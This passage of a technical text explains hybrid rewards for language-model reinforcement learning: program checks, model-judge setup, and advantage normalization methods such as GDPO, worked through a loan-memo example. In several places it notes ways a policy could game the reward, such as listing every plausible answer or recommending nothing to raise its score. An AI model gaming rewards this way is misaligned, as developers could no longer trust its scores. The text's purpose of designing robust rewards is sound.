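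A program that fails still counts towards the judge's limit of three. After the third, the judge must finish its verdicts by reading and name the missing result in its explanations. If there is too little evidence that a response meets a mandatory requirement, the response fails that requirement.

The example program begins by assigning the response text to a variable. If a judge has to copy out the text, a copying error will change the count, and a stray quotation mark can stop the program from running. It is safer for the surrounding system to load the response into the interpreter.

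The judge can also check calculations that have no fixed target to store. One user asked what 120,000 would come to after 30 years and gave no interest rate. A response assumed 3% a year and gave $336,960.71, but the correct amount at that rate is $291,271.50. The rubric required any calculation to be correct under the response's stated assumptions, so the judge marked this one wrong. A stored target would not have worked, because another response could reasonably have assumed 4%.

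This arrangement offers less protection than Yu and colleagues' design when the value is known in advance. The judge sees the whole rubric, including the target when a criterion asks for 1,800 euros. It might then write a program that compares 1,800 with 1,800, with both numbers typed in by the judge. The judge has less opportunity to supply the answer for a word count, because the result depends on the text of the response.

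### Four ways to state the interest

The criterion for the loan memo could read "states the total interest, in euros, on the 6% loan over its full term", with 1,800 as the hidden target. In the easy case, the memo says "1,800 euros". The extractor passes on "1,800", and the program removes the comma before comparing the numbers, because some parsers would otherwise read "1,800" as two numbers, 1 and 800.

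"EUR 1.800" follows the German convention of using a point to separate thousands. An English-language parser reads it as one euro and 80 cents and rejects a correct memo. The extractor can work out the right reading from the rest of the memo. If the memo gives the loan as "EUR 10.000", it clearly uses points to separate thousands, and the extractor should pass on 1800. The target should be hidden from the extractor, which would otherwise choose whichever reading matched it, even in a memo that used points for decimals everywhere else.

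The answer "about 1,800 euros" gives the right number in vague wording. The extractor will probably drop "about", and the program will give full credit. The developer could require an exact figure, but then the extractor would have to judge whether "roughly" or "just under" is exact enough. It is simpler to accept the number and have the model judge assess, under the clarity criterion, whether the vagueness would confuse a borrower. The program's tolerance should stay at a few cents, so that "about 1,790" still fails.

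A correct memo may state two totals, such as 1,800 euros in interest and 11,800 euros in repayments, and its comparison table will also contain the interest on the other two loans. The criterion has to identify one figure, so it mentions both the interest and the 6% loan. If it said only "States the total cost", the extractor could pick the wrong figure.

A memo is difficult to check if it gives the interest as "1,800 or 1,910 euros, depending on the method". An extractor that has to return a single value may choose 1,800, the correct one, and the policy could then learn to list every plausible answer. The extractor should return every value the memo gives for the interest, and the program should give credit only if they all equal the target. This memo would then fail, as it should, because the prompt specified simple interest and a borrower reading the memo still wouldn't know what the loan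 costs.

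## Setting up the model judge for the remaining criteria

Programs check the loan memo's interest figure, word limit and table. A model judges the other two criteria in the rubric, which are whether a lay reader can follow the memo and whether its tone is candid without being alarming. The developer has to choose the model, decide what to include in its input and set the range of answers it can give.

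### One criterion at a time or all at once

Peng and colleagues check all the judged constraints in a single pass, which saves computation but returns only one verdict, 1 if the response meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. Their training prompts contain nearly five such constraints on average, and a response that misses one scores the same as a response that misses them all. A clear loan memo with one alarming sentence would score the same as memo C, which is both opaque and alarming.

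Weng and colleagues have the judge decide each criterion independently. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, makes one call per criterion by default, mainly to avoid the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality influences the verdict on another. For example, a judge that has just found memo C hard to follow may also mark down its tone.

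A judge can also read the whole rubric in one call and return a verdict on each criterion, as in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025). In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch tested three inexpensive judges with one call per rubric and with one call per criterion, using 5,003 response-criterion pairs that people had already labelled. The figures shifted a little but the main conclusions did not, and separate calls raised the cost by far less than the number of criteria would suggest. Getting a verdict on each criterion probably matters more than making a separate call for each one.

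Separate calls also need criteria that make sense on their own. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) shows the judge only the response and one criterion, without the prompt. Such a judge could not tell whether a memo "recommends the cheapest loan", so the criterion would have to name the loan.

| | What one judgement covers | Scale | Reference text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | all judged constraints, one verdict | 0 or 1 | no |
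| Rezaei and colleagues | whole rubric, one verdict per criterion | 0 or 1 | no |
| Tkachenko and colleagues | one criterion | yes or no | no |
| Weng and colleagues | one criterion | yes, part or no | no |
| Yu and colleagues | whole rubric, one verdict per criterion | 0, 0.5 or 1 | yes |
| Liu and Wang | whole rubric, one verdict per criterion | 0 or 1 for hard rules, 0 to 100 for principles | no |

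### Wording the question

The judge prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) asks about one criterion at a time and has the judge write its explanation before its verdict. It requires a response to meet every part of a criterion, but not to cover every item in a list that follows "such as", "for example" or "including". If the loan rubric asks for "risks such as late fees and rate changes", a memo that discusses only late fees can pass.

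Some criteria describe something bad. For example, a rubric might subtract points if the memo "promises that the bank will approve the loan". The judge should answer "met" when the memo makes the promise and "not met" when it doesn't. A judge that takes "met" to mean "good" will reverse the penalty.

Rewording the criterion as "does not promise approval" avoids the confusion, but then an empty memo would earn credit. When Tkachenko and colleagues refined a rubric for a medical emergency, their pipeline removed several "does not…" criteria because an evasive or weak response could satisfy them. It seems better to keep the penalty and explain it in the prompt.

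Adding graded examples to the prompt helps some judges and not others. In *Autorubric*, five examples raised a judge's accuracy on students' chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%. On a set of chatbot conversations, two judges did worse without the examples, by 0.6 and 2.7 points, but a third did better by 2.1 points. Shuffling the order of the answer options, a common precaution against bias, had similarly mixed effects. A developer should test both on responses with known verdicts before adopting them.

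A reference text shows the judge what a correct answer contains. Yu and colleagues supply one for each judged criterion, which makes sense because their judge can't see the image the question is about. In the loan rubric, a reference could help the judge score "explains how it arrives at the cost", for example by giving the interest as the amount times the rate times the number of years, but it would help little with scoring tone.

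A judge given a reference answer may treat its incidental details as requirements. Tkachenko and colleagues ran into this problem when they had a model compare responses with an expert's answer and turn the flaws it found into rubric criteria. The new criteria tended to demand the expert's particular choices. The judge therefore needs an explicit instruction to accept other correct approaches.

### Two levels, three or a hundred

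With only two levels, many responses tie, and a memo that is much clearer than other passable ones gets no extra credit. A finer scale can separate these responses, but the judge may not use it reliably.

Liu and Wang used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes their rubrics. The model shifted from hard rules towards principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100, and ties between two chat responses fell from 3.5% to 0.9% of pairs. But the judge was less accurate on pairs decided by principles than on pairs decided by hard rules, which offset the gain from fewer ties.

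The results on chatbot conversations in *Autorubric* support the same conclusion. The judge matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, 87% of the time. On four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it chose the exact level only 38–58% of the time, though it came within one level in 85–93% of cases. The comparison is rough because there was only one yes-or-no criterion, and factual accuracy may be easier to judge than helpfulness. An error of one level is also less serious than a wrong yes or no, which moves the verdict from one end of the scale to the other.

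Small random differences in a judge's ratings can have a large effect on training. Suppose four memos are equally clear and otherwise tied, and the judge rates their clarity at 82, 78, 80 and 80. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns these ratings into advantages of +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0, so the policy learns from noise. A judge that scores on only two or three levels would probably give all four memos the same verdict.

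Three levels are a reasonable default for qualities that come in degrees, as long as the prompt describes each level. For the clarity criterion, a memo could earn 1 if someone who has never borrowed money could say which loan it recommends and why, 0.5 if they could name the loan but not the reason, and 0 if they could do neither. Without such descriptions, the judge can apply "partly clear" differently from one call to the next.

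A consistently harsh or lenient judge causes less trouble than an erratic one. In *Autorubric*, the judge scored the conversations an average of 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In the later comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, the language-model judges rated responses lower than people did on six of seven datasets with graded scales. If the judge adds or subtracts the same amount for every response in a group, subtracting the group average removes the error. The error can still matter when a rule compares the score with a fixed threshold, or when judge scores and check results have to be on the same scale.

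### An overall score beside the criteria

Weng and colleagues also have the judge give the whole response a single score from 0 to 10, which they divide by 10. The judge receives the prompt and the response but no rubric or reference. This score is meant to catch problems that separate criteria miss, such as poor coherence or a bad trade-off between two qualities. For example, a loan memo could pass all five criteria and still include a made-up arrangement fee for one of the loans. No criterion mentions fees because nobody expected the policy to add one, but a judge scoring the whole memo can still give it a lower score.

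The overall score helped when Weng and colleagues used the reward to pick the best of several finished responses. On the RewardBench v2 benchmark, the rubric alone scored 77.0, the overall score alone 80.0 and the two together 84.7. The rubric was weakest relative to the overall score on factual accuracy (69.4 against 76.8) and on following precise instructions. The factual accuracy result fits the example of the invented fee, because a rubric written before the response can't anticipate every false statement.

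Adding the overall score helped much less in training. Weng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different versions of the reward and averaged its scores on three benchmarks. The average rose from 40.3 to 47.2 with the rubric alone and to 47.8 with the overall score added. That 0.6-point difference is close to the variation between repeated evaluations. It may be small because they steadily reduced the weight of the overall score during training, on the theory that it helps most early on. They did not test other schedules.

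An overall score works less well than a good rubric, at least for writing. On WritingBench, the same model improved from 50.4 to 53.2 with the overall score alone and to 57.9 with the rubric alone. Rezaei and colleagues found that whether a rubric does better than an overall score depends on the rubric's quality. On general prompts, training on a judge's single rating raised the policy's score from 55.4 to 58.8, and training on model-written rubrics gave the same result. Only human-written rubrics did better, at 61.0, but they had an advantage because the test also used human-written rubrics.

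### How much the choice of judge matters

Peng and colleagues trained the same policy with four different judges and left the program checks unchanged. The table gives the policy's scores in percent. IFEval and Multi-IF test whether a model follows instructions, with Multi-IF doing so over several turns of conversation. CFBench covers a broad range of constraints.

| Judge during training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
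|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| 7B reasoning model, trained on QwQ's judgements | 80.0 | 52.7 | 70.0 |
| 7B reasoning model, without that training | 77.1 | 49.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, not a reasoning model | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |
| No reinforcement learning | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |

Replacing QwQ with a 72B model, more than twice its size, lost almost half of the improvement on IFEval. The untrained 7B reasoning model did as well as the 72B model, so reasoning ability seems to have mattered more than size. Peng and colleagues collected about 130,000 of QwQ's judgements to train the smaller judge, which recovered part of the gap at a lower running cost. On CFBench, however, the choice of judge made hardly any difference.

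The large effect on IFEval is surprising, because that benchmark mostly tests requirements that code can check, and code was already checking length, format and keywords in every run. The effect is probably due to the judge supplying half of the reward, so its mistakes can cancel differences in the code's scores. Suppose two memos are equally well written, but only the first stays within the word limit. They should earn 1.0 and 0.5. If the judge wrongly fails the first memo, both earn 0.5, and the policy learns nothing about the word limit from comparing them.

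The quality of the judges could not be judged from the training reward. The untrained 7B judge gave higher rewards than QwQ at the start, but its rewards grew little and the policy trained with it was worse. A high initial reward may only mean that the judge is lenient.

Peng and colleagues suggest that the 72B model struggled because their setup asks for one verdict on all the constraints, which takes step-by-step reasoning. A judge that handles one criterion at a time may need less reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this indirectly with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. One of them, Jev, was significantly less accurate than the language-model judges in only four of 27 comparisons, all on graded scales. It also cost far less. Using more reasoning effort or a more expensive model did not change the study's conclusions. However,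 the study measured agreement with human labels and did not train a policy on the verdicts.

### Training a judge for the job

Yu and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning to improve the model's value extraction and to teach it to judge. They took the median verdict of several frontier models on each criterion as the correct one, and rewarded the model for well-formed output and for matching the verdicts and extracted values. They did not supervise its written reasoning. For comparison, they fine-tuned a copy directly on example outputs. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 held-out responses.

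| | Untrained | Fine-tuned on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the assigned path and check | 82.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Passes on the right value | 91.5 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| Gives the right credit on judged criteria | 77.0 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Handles a criterion correctly overall | 71.7 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| Handles every criterion of a response correctly | 51.9 | 85.5 | 87.3 |

Most of the improvement came with ordinary fine-tuning, which is simpler to run. Before training, the grader made at least one mistake on nearly half of the responses, so using an off-the-shelf model of this size would have been risky.

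Even at 95% accuracy per criterion, the grader gets something wrong in 12.7% of responses, or about one in eight, because each response gives it several chances to make a mistake. The test rubrics average 3.15 criteria. If mistakes were independent, the share of responses without any would be

0.95^3.15 ≈ 0.85

The measured 87.3% is slightly better, probably because mistakes tend to occur on the same difficult responses. With the same accuracy and independent mistakes, the judge would make at least one error on 23% of responses if the rubric had five criteria and on 64% if it had twenty. Many of these errors change the reward only slightly, but a mistake on a mandatory criterion can remove all of a response's credit.

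These accuracies measure agreement with other models. If the frontier models make the same mistakes, the trained grader will learn those mistakes and still score well on the test.

### Agreement with experts and between runs

Tkachenko and colleagues compared four model judges' grades with experts' grades on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs from professional fields. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The best judge, GPT-5 mini, reached 0.581, and the other three were within 0.03 of it. Switching to the benchmark's original prompt changed kappa by at most about 0.03, so neither the choice of model nor the prompt wording made much difference among these capable judges.

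Part of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task. When people without the relevant expertise graded 367 of the criteria, their kappa with the experts was 0.281, compared with 0.455 for GPT-5 mini on the same criteria. Rezaei and colleagues also found expert material harder to grade. They collected human verdicts on responses to 1,000 prompts and measured how often a grader would rank a criterion the response met above one it did not, where guessing gives 0.5. The graders averaged 0.811 on general prompts and 0.768 on expert ones.

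GPT-5 mini was far more consistent with itself than with the experts. Over eight repeated runs, its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria. Most of its mistakes are therefore not random, and asking again will usually produce the same mistake. A judge's score s can be thought of as

s = q + b + e

where q is the score the response deserves, b is an error the judge makes every time and e is an error that varies from run to run. Averaging five judgements reduces the typical size of e by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, but leaves b unchanged.

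This partly explains why averaging helps in some studies and not in others. Liu and Wang had their model judge each response five times and compared the average scores. Accuracy at picking the preferred response rose from 68.1% to 73.5%, above the 71.7% that the much stronger teacher model achieved with one judgement. Their judge has only 4 billion parameters and scores many criteria from 0 to 100, so its scores can vary a lot by chance. Ties also counted as errors, and averages rarely tie, so some of the gain may have come from breaking ties.

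In *Autorubric*, by contrast, repeating the same judge three or five times improved one model by at most 1.1 points and made another 2.0 to 4.1 points worse. Combining three different models was less accurate than using the best one alone. Different models also share many errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the language-model judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident mistakes, compared with the roughly 50% expected if errors were independent.

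A developer can test whether averaging scores from repeated judge runs is worthwhile by running the judge twice on a few hundred responses that people have graded. If the two runs often disagree, averaging should help. If they agree with each other but not with the human grades, clearer criteria or a different judge would help more.

### When the judge cannot decide

Some responses do not contain enough information for a verdict. For example, a criterion may ask whether a memo's reasons support the loan it recommends, but the memo recommends no loan. A judge forced to answer yes or no would have to guess, so *Autorubric* lets it answer that it cannot assess the criterion. The developer then decides how this answer affects the score.

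If the memo meets the other four criteria, leaving the fifth out of the calculation gives 4/4 = 1.0. Counting it as zero gives 4/5 = 0.8, and half credit gives 0.9. Leaving it out is the usual setting in *Autorubric*'s experiments, which is sensible for evaluation but creates a bad incentive in training. A memo that recommends a loan for poor reasons scores 0.8, so the policy would score higher by recommending nothing.

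During training, a criterion should score zero when the response lacks evidence it was supposed to provide, as mandatory requirements do in Liu and Wang's system. If a criterion doesn't apply to the prompt, the developer should remove it for every response in the group, because removing it for only one would mean scoring that response against a different rubric.

Technical failures need different treatment because a timeout or an unreadable verdict gives no information about the response. Tkachenko and colleagues allow up to three grading attempts. They sample eight responses per prompt and discard the whole group if fewer than six get valid grades. Scoring failures as zero would be simpler but would teach the policy to avoid whatever happened to crash the grader.

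## Putting check results and judge scores on a common scale

A hybrid reward adds program results to judge scores, so the developer has to decide how much a point from the judge is worth compared with a point from the program. Most systems start by putting both on a scale from 0 to 1. Weng and colleagues do this so that the judge's overall score, originally out of 10, can't dominate the rest of the reward. But two components with the same range can still influence training very unequally.

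### Nominal and effective weight

Suppose the policy writes four new memos for the loan prompt, and the reward has only two components, each with a weight of one half. A program checks the interest figure, and a judge scores clarity from 0 to 1.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest check | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clarity score | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
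| Reward | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| Advantage | +0.89 | +1.10 | −1.10 | −0.89 |

The check results have a standard deviation of 0.50 and the clarity scores one of 0.056, so the check dominates by about nine to one. The weight of one half in the formula is the nominal weight. The effective weight is the share of the differences between responses that a component actually produces. For a component k with nominal weight wₖ and standard deviation σₖ, it is roughly

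effective weight = wₖσₖ / (w₁σ₁ + … + wₙσₙ)

This gives the check about 0.90 and the judge about 0.10. The judge's score determines only that B ranks above A and D above C. The formula ignores correlation between components, which matters a little here because the clearer memos tend to have the wrong figure.

Examiners face the same problem when they combine a multiple-choice paper with an essay. If essay marks all fall between 60 and 70 while multiple-choice marks run from 20 to 95, the ranking depends mostly on the multiple-choice marks, even if each paper counts for half of the total.

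Multiplying the judge's weight by nine would balance the two components in this group, but the effective weights vary between groups. If all four memos state the right interest, they get the same check score, and only the judge's scores separate them. The rewards then differ by at most 0.075, but dividing by their standard deviation turns them into advantages of −1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and +1.34. The gap between A and D is 2.68, compared with 1.78 when D had the wrong figure. As with the equally clear memos that a judge rated between 78 and 82, much of that gap may be noise.

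Weng and colleagues measured how much judge noise affects the advantages. They took 100 prompts with 16 responses each, chosen so that the responses differed in which program checks they passed, and scored every group ten times. The advantage of a response changed sign in 18.6% of cases without the program checks and in 11.8% with them. A program returns the same result every time, so letting the checks dominate to some extent makes training more stable.

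### Normalizing each component separately

One way to equalize the spreads is to normalize each component before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, call this group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization. For component k of response i, the method computes

Aₖᵢ = (rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

and then adds the results with their weights:

Aᵢ = w₁A₁ᵢ + … + wₙAₙᵢ

The last step normalizes these sums over the whole training batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps the advantages from growing as a developer adds components. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

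In the loan example, the check results become +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the clarity scores become −1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and +1.34. The sums are −0.34 for A, +1.45 for B, −1.45 for C and +0.34 for D. D now outranks A, so training reinforces D, which gives the borrower the wrong interest, and discourages A, which gives the right interest.

The formula worked as designed. A and D differ by 2 standard deviations on the check and by 2.68 on clarity, so D ranks above A. Raising the check's weight to 1.5 would put A back in front, but a larger group can contain clarity scores extreme enough to reverse the order again. If no amount of clarity should make up for a wrong figure, the developer needs a gate or a strict order of priority.

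Separate normalization also makes a check count for more when the group is nearly unanimous. If a share p of the responses passes, the gap between a pass and a fail is

1 / √(p(1 − p))

Dividing check results by the group's standard deviation puts a pass and a fail 2 apart when half the group passes and about 3 apart when seven responses out of eight do. A parsing mistake, such as misreading "EUR 1.800", therefore lowers a memo's score especially sharply when every other memo in the group passes.

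### What GDPO fixes

Liu and colleagues designed GDPO to prevent a loss of information that can occur when rewards are added before they are scaled. In their setting, a simple example has two responses per group and two pass-or-fail rewards. In one group, the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another, the second response earns both, so the totals are 0 and 2. If the algorithm adds the rewards and then divides by the standard deviation, both groups get the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, as Liu and colleagues do. The population version would give larger ones.) GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first group and ±1.41 in the second, so the response that earned both rewards is reinforced more strongly.

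In another example, Liu and colleagues mistakenly write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages to three responses with equal total rewards. The responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so all three totals are 1. Each response's second score is one minus its first, so the normalized values cancel and every advantage is zero.

They compared the two methods on tool calling, mathematics and programming. The tool-calling model earned 0 or 1 for format and between −3 and 3 for calling the right tools with the right inputs. The mathematics models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The table gives percentages, and its tool-calling figures are averages over five training runs. AIME is a mathematics competition.

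| Task and model size | Measure | Untrained | Rewards summed first | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME, 1.5B | correct answers | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | over the length limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, 7B | correct answers | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | over the length limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

GDPO did better in every row, although on AIME the length limit reduced both methods' accuracy below the untrained model's. On programming tasks with three rewards, the two methods' code passed about the same number of tests, but GDPO's code had fewer bugs and its responses usually exceeded the length limit less often.

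Programs computed all of these rewards. Small differences between a program's scores are usually real, so magnifying them does little harm. The results therefore don't show what happens when one component is a noisy judge.

Liu and colleagues also found that changing a reward's nominal weight can have little effect. When they lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute this to the difference in difficulty, since a model can learn to write short answers much faster than correct ones.

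The GDPO formula suggests another reason. Once nearly every answer is short enough, a single overlong one in a group of 16 gets a normalized length score of about −3.9. Halving the length weight reduces the penalty only to about −1.9, while a correct answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets +1.

### Separate normalization with model judges

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to scores from model judges. The policy writes image captions and receives three rewards, each between 0 and 1. Precision is the share of the caption's statements that refer to something a person could point to and that a model can confirm in the image. Recall is the share of a reference caption's statements that the new caption covers. The third reward measures how clear, fluent and coherent the writing is.

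Separate normalization raised the score on a benchmark of accuracy and completeness from the untrained model's 43.3 to 52.0. When Ye and colleagues added the rewards before normalizing them, the score fell to 38.0. The captions were also less than half as long as with separate normalization, which is consistent with the model raising its precision by including fewer claims.

Ye and colleagues explain the difference with a proof that adding the scores before normalizing them hides trade-offs. A caption with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 gets the same advantage as one with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9, because only the total counts. This isn't obviously a fault, since a developer who gives precision and recall equal weight is treating the two captions as equally good. Normalizing each score separately breaks the tie according to how much each score varies in the group, which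 is unrelated to either caption's quality. The improvement more likely comes from balancing the effective weights, so that no single component dominates training.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit. Its models, which answer questions about images, were about 2% more accurate on average when trained with GDPO than with summed rewards. The paper describes two weaknesses of summing rewards before normalizing them. The reward with the largest scale dominates the shared standard deviation, and when one reward rises as another falls, the totals bunch together and dividing by their small spread magnifies noise.

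Their version of the formula adds a small constant ε to each standard deviation, which prevents division by zero when, for example, every response has the right format. When a judge's scores differ by only a few hundredths, a tiny ε doesn't stop the formula from magnifying those differences, but a larger one could act as a noise floor. With ε = 0.05 in the loan example, the clarity values for A and D shrink from ±1.34 to ±0.71, while the check results shrink only from ±1 to ±0.91. A then gets +0.20 and D gets −0.20, which restores the correct order. A developer could set ε to the typical variation between repeated judge runs, though this would need testing in training.

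*DECOMPOSER* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses the closest match to the loan memo's reward. Its models turn a list of musical notes into a short program that plays the same music. Code runs the program and measures how well its notes match the original in pitch, timing and instrument. A judge answers 12 yes-or-no questions about whether the program is easy to read and edit, and the share of "yes" answers is the readability score. Kim and colleagues normalize the two scores separately and give them weights of 1.0 and 0.5.

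Changing the judge's weight had the intended effect. With the weight at zero, the programs matched the music better but were often long lists of individual notes. Higher weights made the programs more readable but less faithful to the music. These experiments varied the weight and the starting model, so they don't show whether the weight would have worked as well with summed rewards.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

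Weng and colleagues avoid magnifying small differences by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. They add the components first, subtract the group average and multiply by a constant:

Aᵢ = 6 × (rᵢ − mean(r))

When one group has rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another has rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, dividing each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation gives both groups the same advantages, −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Multiplying the differences by a fixed 6 instead gives −3, 0 and +3 for the first group and −0.3, 0 and +0.3 for the second. This is the same as dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.17 for every group.

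If all four loan memos state the right interest, this method gives A and D advantages of only −0.23 and +0.23, compared with +1.28 and −1.28 in the original group. The judge still has as little influence within the original group as before, because the multiplier applies to the total and leaves the nine-to-one ratio unchanged.

Weng and colleagues tested the change in a small diagnostic experiment that used a different judge from their main training runs. The two versions performed similarly at first, but the one without the standard deviation then improved faster and peaked higher, both in training reward and on an instruction-following test. They don't present this as a main result, and it is weak evidence for a general rule.

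Liu and colleagues got the opposite result when they left out the standard deviation on the tool-calling task. The 1.5B model's average accuracy was 29.3%, close to the 30.2% it reached with the standard deviation included, but none of its outputs had the correct format. They attribute this to unstable training, though the scales of the two rewards may also have contributed. When all responses in a group call the tools equally well, only the format reward varies, by at most 1 point. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the resulting advantages about as large as those in other groups. Without that step, they are small compared with the advantages in groups where tool-calling scores differ by as much as 6 points. Weng and colleagues' reward components all run from 0 to 1, so their system is less exposed to this problem.

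### Stretching and ranking scores within a group

Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion within the group before adding the criteria together. Some of their program checks give scores that cluster near the top. A text with one mistake and a text with ten can both score above 0.9 for similarity, for example, so the difference barely affects the reward. For a threshold τ, the new score is

s′ = ℓ + (u − ℓ) × (s − min) / (max − min)

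where min and max are the lowest and highest scores in the group. The lower limit ℓ is 0 if the lowest score is below the threshold and 0.5 otherwise. The upper limit u is 1 if the highest score is above the threshold and 0.5 otherwise. If all scores are equal, they become u when they lie above the threshold and ℓ when they don't.

At a threshold of 0.5, similarity scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 in one group become 0.50, 0.78 and 1. Scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 in another group become 0, 0.17 and 0.50. The limits keep a group of uniformly poor responses from being scaled up to full credit.

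The last figure causes a problem, however, because Yu and colleagues count a response as failing an essential criterion only if its rescaled score is below 0.5. The best of three failing responses therefore no longer counts as a failure. Using the original scores for that decision would be safer.

The rescaling has no effect on their judge, which gives only 0, 0.5 or 1, because at a threshold of 0.5 the formula leaves any mix of these scores unchanged. If the judge used a finer scale, clarity scores of 0.98 and 0.99 would become 0.5 and 1, which makes sense for a similarity that a program has computed but not for a judge's impression. In the loan example, the clarity scores would become 0.50, 0.83, 0.67 and 1. The check would then outweigh the judge by 2.7 to one instead of nine to one, and A would still rank above D.

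A single extreme score can also shrink the differences between the other scores. In Kim and colleagues' system, a program that fails to run gets a negative score on both components. Suppose three programs have readability scores of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and a fourth gets a penalty of −1. After normalization, the three working programs score +0.51, +0.58 and +0.64, so training hardly distinguishes between them.

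Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*, limit such effects by using only the rank of each reward. Their method, TACE, computes

Aᵢ = Φ⁻¹((rankᵢ − 0.5) / N)

where N is the number of responses and Φ⁻¹ converts a share between 0 and 1 into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Four different rewards always become −1.15, −0.32, +0.32 and +1.15, and tied rewards receive the average of their values. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 1.53, whereas ordinary normalization can produce 2.65.

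TACE also changes how an advantage is shared among the tokens of a response. When Chen and colleagues replaced only the ranking step with ordinary normalization, accuracy fell by 4.4 to 6.1 points on three tests of visual reasoning. But on two other tests, the full method did worse than the untrained model, scoring 45.6 against 54.1 on one. They didn't test the version without ranking on those two. The method also received a single reward per response, so its value for hybrid rewards is unknown.

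Ranking works poorly for a judge with a fine scale. If four memos score 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.804, they get the same advantages as four memos ranging from terrible to excellent. Chen and colleagues mention an older alternative, EMA-GRPO, which divides by a running estimate of the standard deviation for each type of task, so one group with nearly equal scores would have little effect on the divisor.

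Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, have the judge compare responses in pairs. For each criterion, a response's score is the share of the other responses in its group that it beats. They subtract the group average but don't divide by the standard deviation.

If the judge's comparisons followed the clarity scores in the loan example, A would beat none of the others, C one, B two and D all three. Their scores would be 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The standard deviation would be 0.37, much closer to the check's 0.50. With equal weights, A and D would tie.

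Pairwise scores spread out whenever the judge ranks the responses consistently, even if the responses are equally good and the judge picks winners on trivial differences. Scoring eight responses on one criterion also takes 28 comparisons instead of eight separate judgements. Motwani and colleagues' model, trained on pairwise scores, won 73.9% of comparisons with the original model on a fiction benchmark, against 57.5% for a model trained on ordinary rubric scores. But they also introduced the criteria one at a time during training, so the pairwise scores may not account for the whole improvement.

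The next table applies five of these methods to the loan example. The last two columns assume that all four memos state the right interest and that the clarity scores stay the same. The GDPO figures leave out the final step over the batch.

| Method | A, right interest | D, wrong interest | A, all right | D, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then divide by the standard deviation | +0.89 | −0.89 | −1.34 | +1.34 |
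| Normalize separately, then add (GDPO) | −0.34 | +0.34 | −1.34 | +1.34 |
| Add, subtract the average, multiply by 6 | +1.28 | −1.28 | −0.23 | +0.23 |
| Rescale within the group, add, divide by the standard deviation | +0.56 | −0.56 | −1.34 | +1.34 |
| Rank separately, then add | −0.42 | +0.42 | −1.15 | +1.15 |

Only the fixed multiplier both keeps A ahead of D and prevents small differences in clarity from producing large advantages. It looks like the best starting point for a reward with a noisy judge, provided all components have similar ranges. The judge still has little influence when the check results differ, but a developer can correct that by rescaling the judge's scores with the same constants for every group.

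### Equal spread and equal meaning

Two components can have the same spread without being equally informative. Suppose a judge and a program each give pass-or-fail verdicts and pass about half of the responses. Their standard deviations are then almost equal, but if the judge makes more mistakes than the program, more of its spread is error.

Let a be the false positive rate among responses that truly fail a criterion, and b the false negative rate among those that truly meet it. Responses that truly pass then get an average verdict of 1 − b, and responses that truly fail get an average of a. The difference between them is

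(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the difference between the average scores of correct and incorrect responses is 1 minus the grader's false positive and false negative rates. With perfect grading, the difference is 1. It is 0.75 for a judge with 15% false positives and 10% false negatives, and 0.94 for a program check with 1% false positives and 5% false negatives. Hou's formula for randomly reversed verdicts, 1 − 2ε, is the special case in which both rates equal ε.

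If v is the verdict, the corrected score is

q = (v − a) / (1 − a − b)

| | Judge | Program check |
|---|---|---|
| False positives (a) | 15% | 1% |
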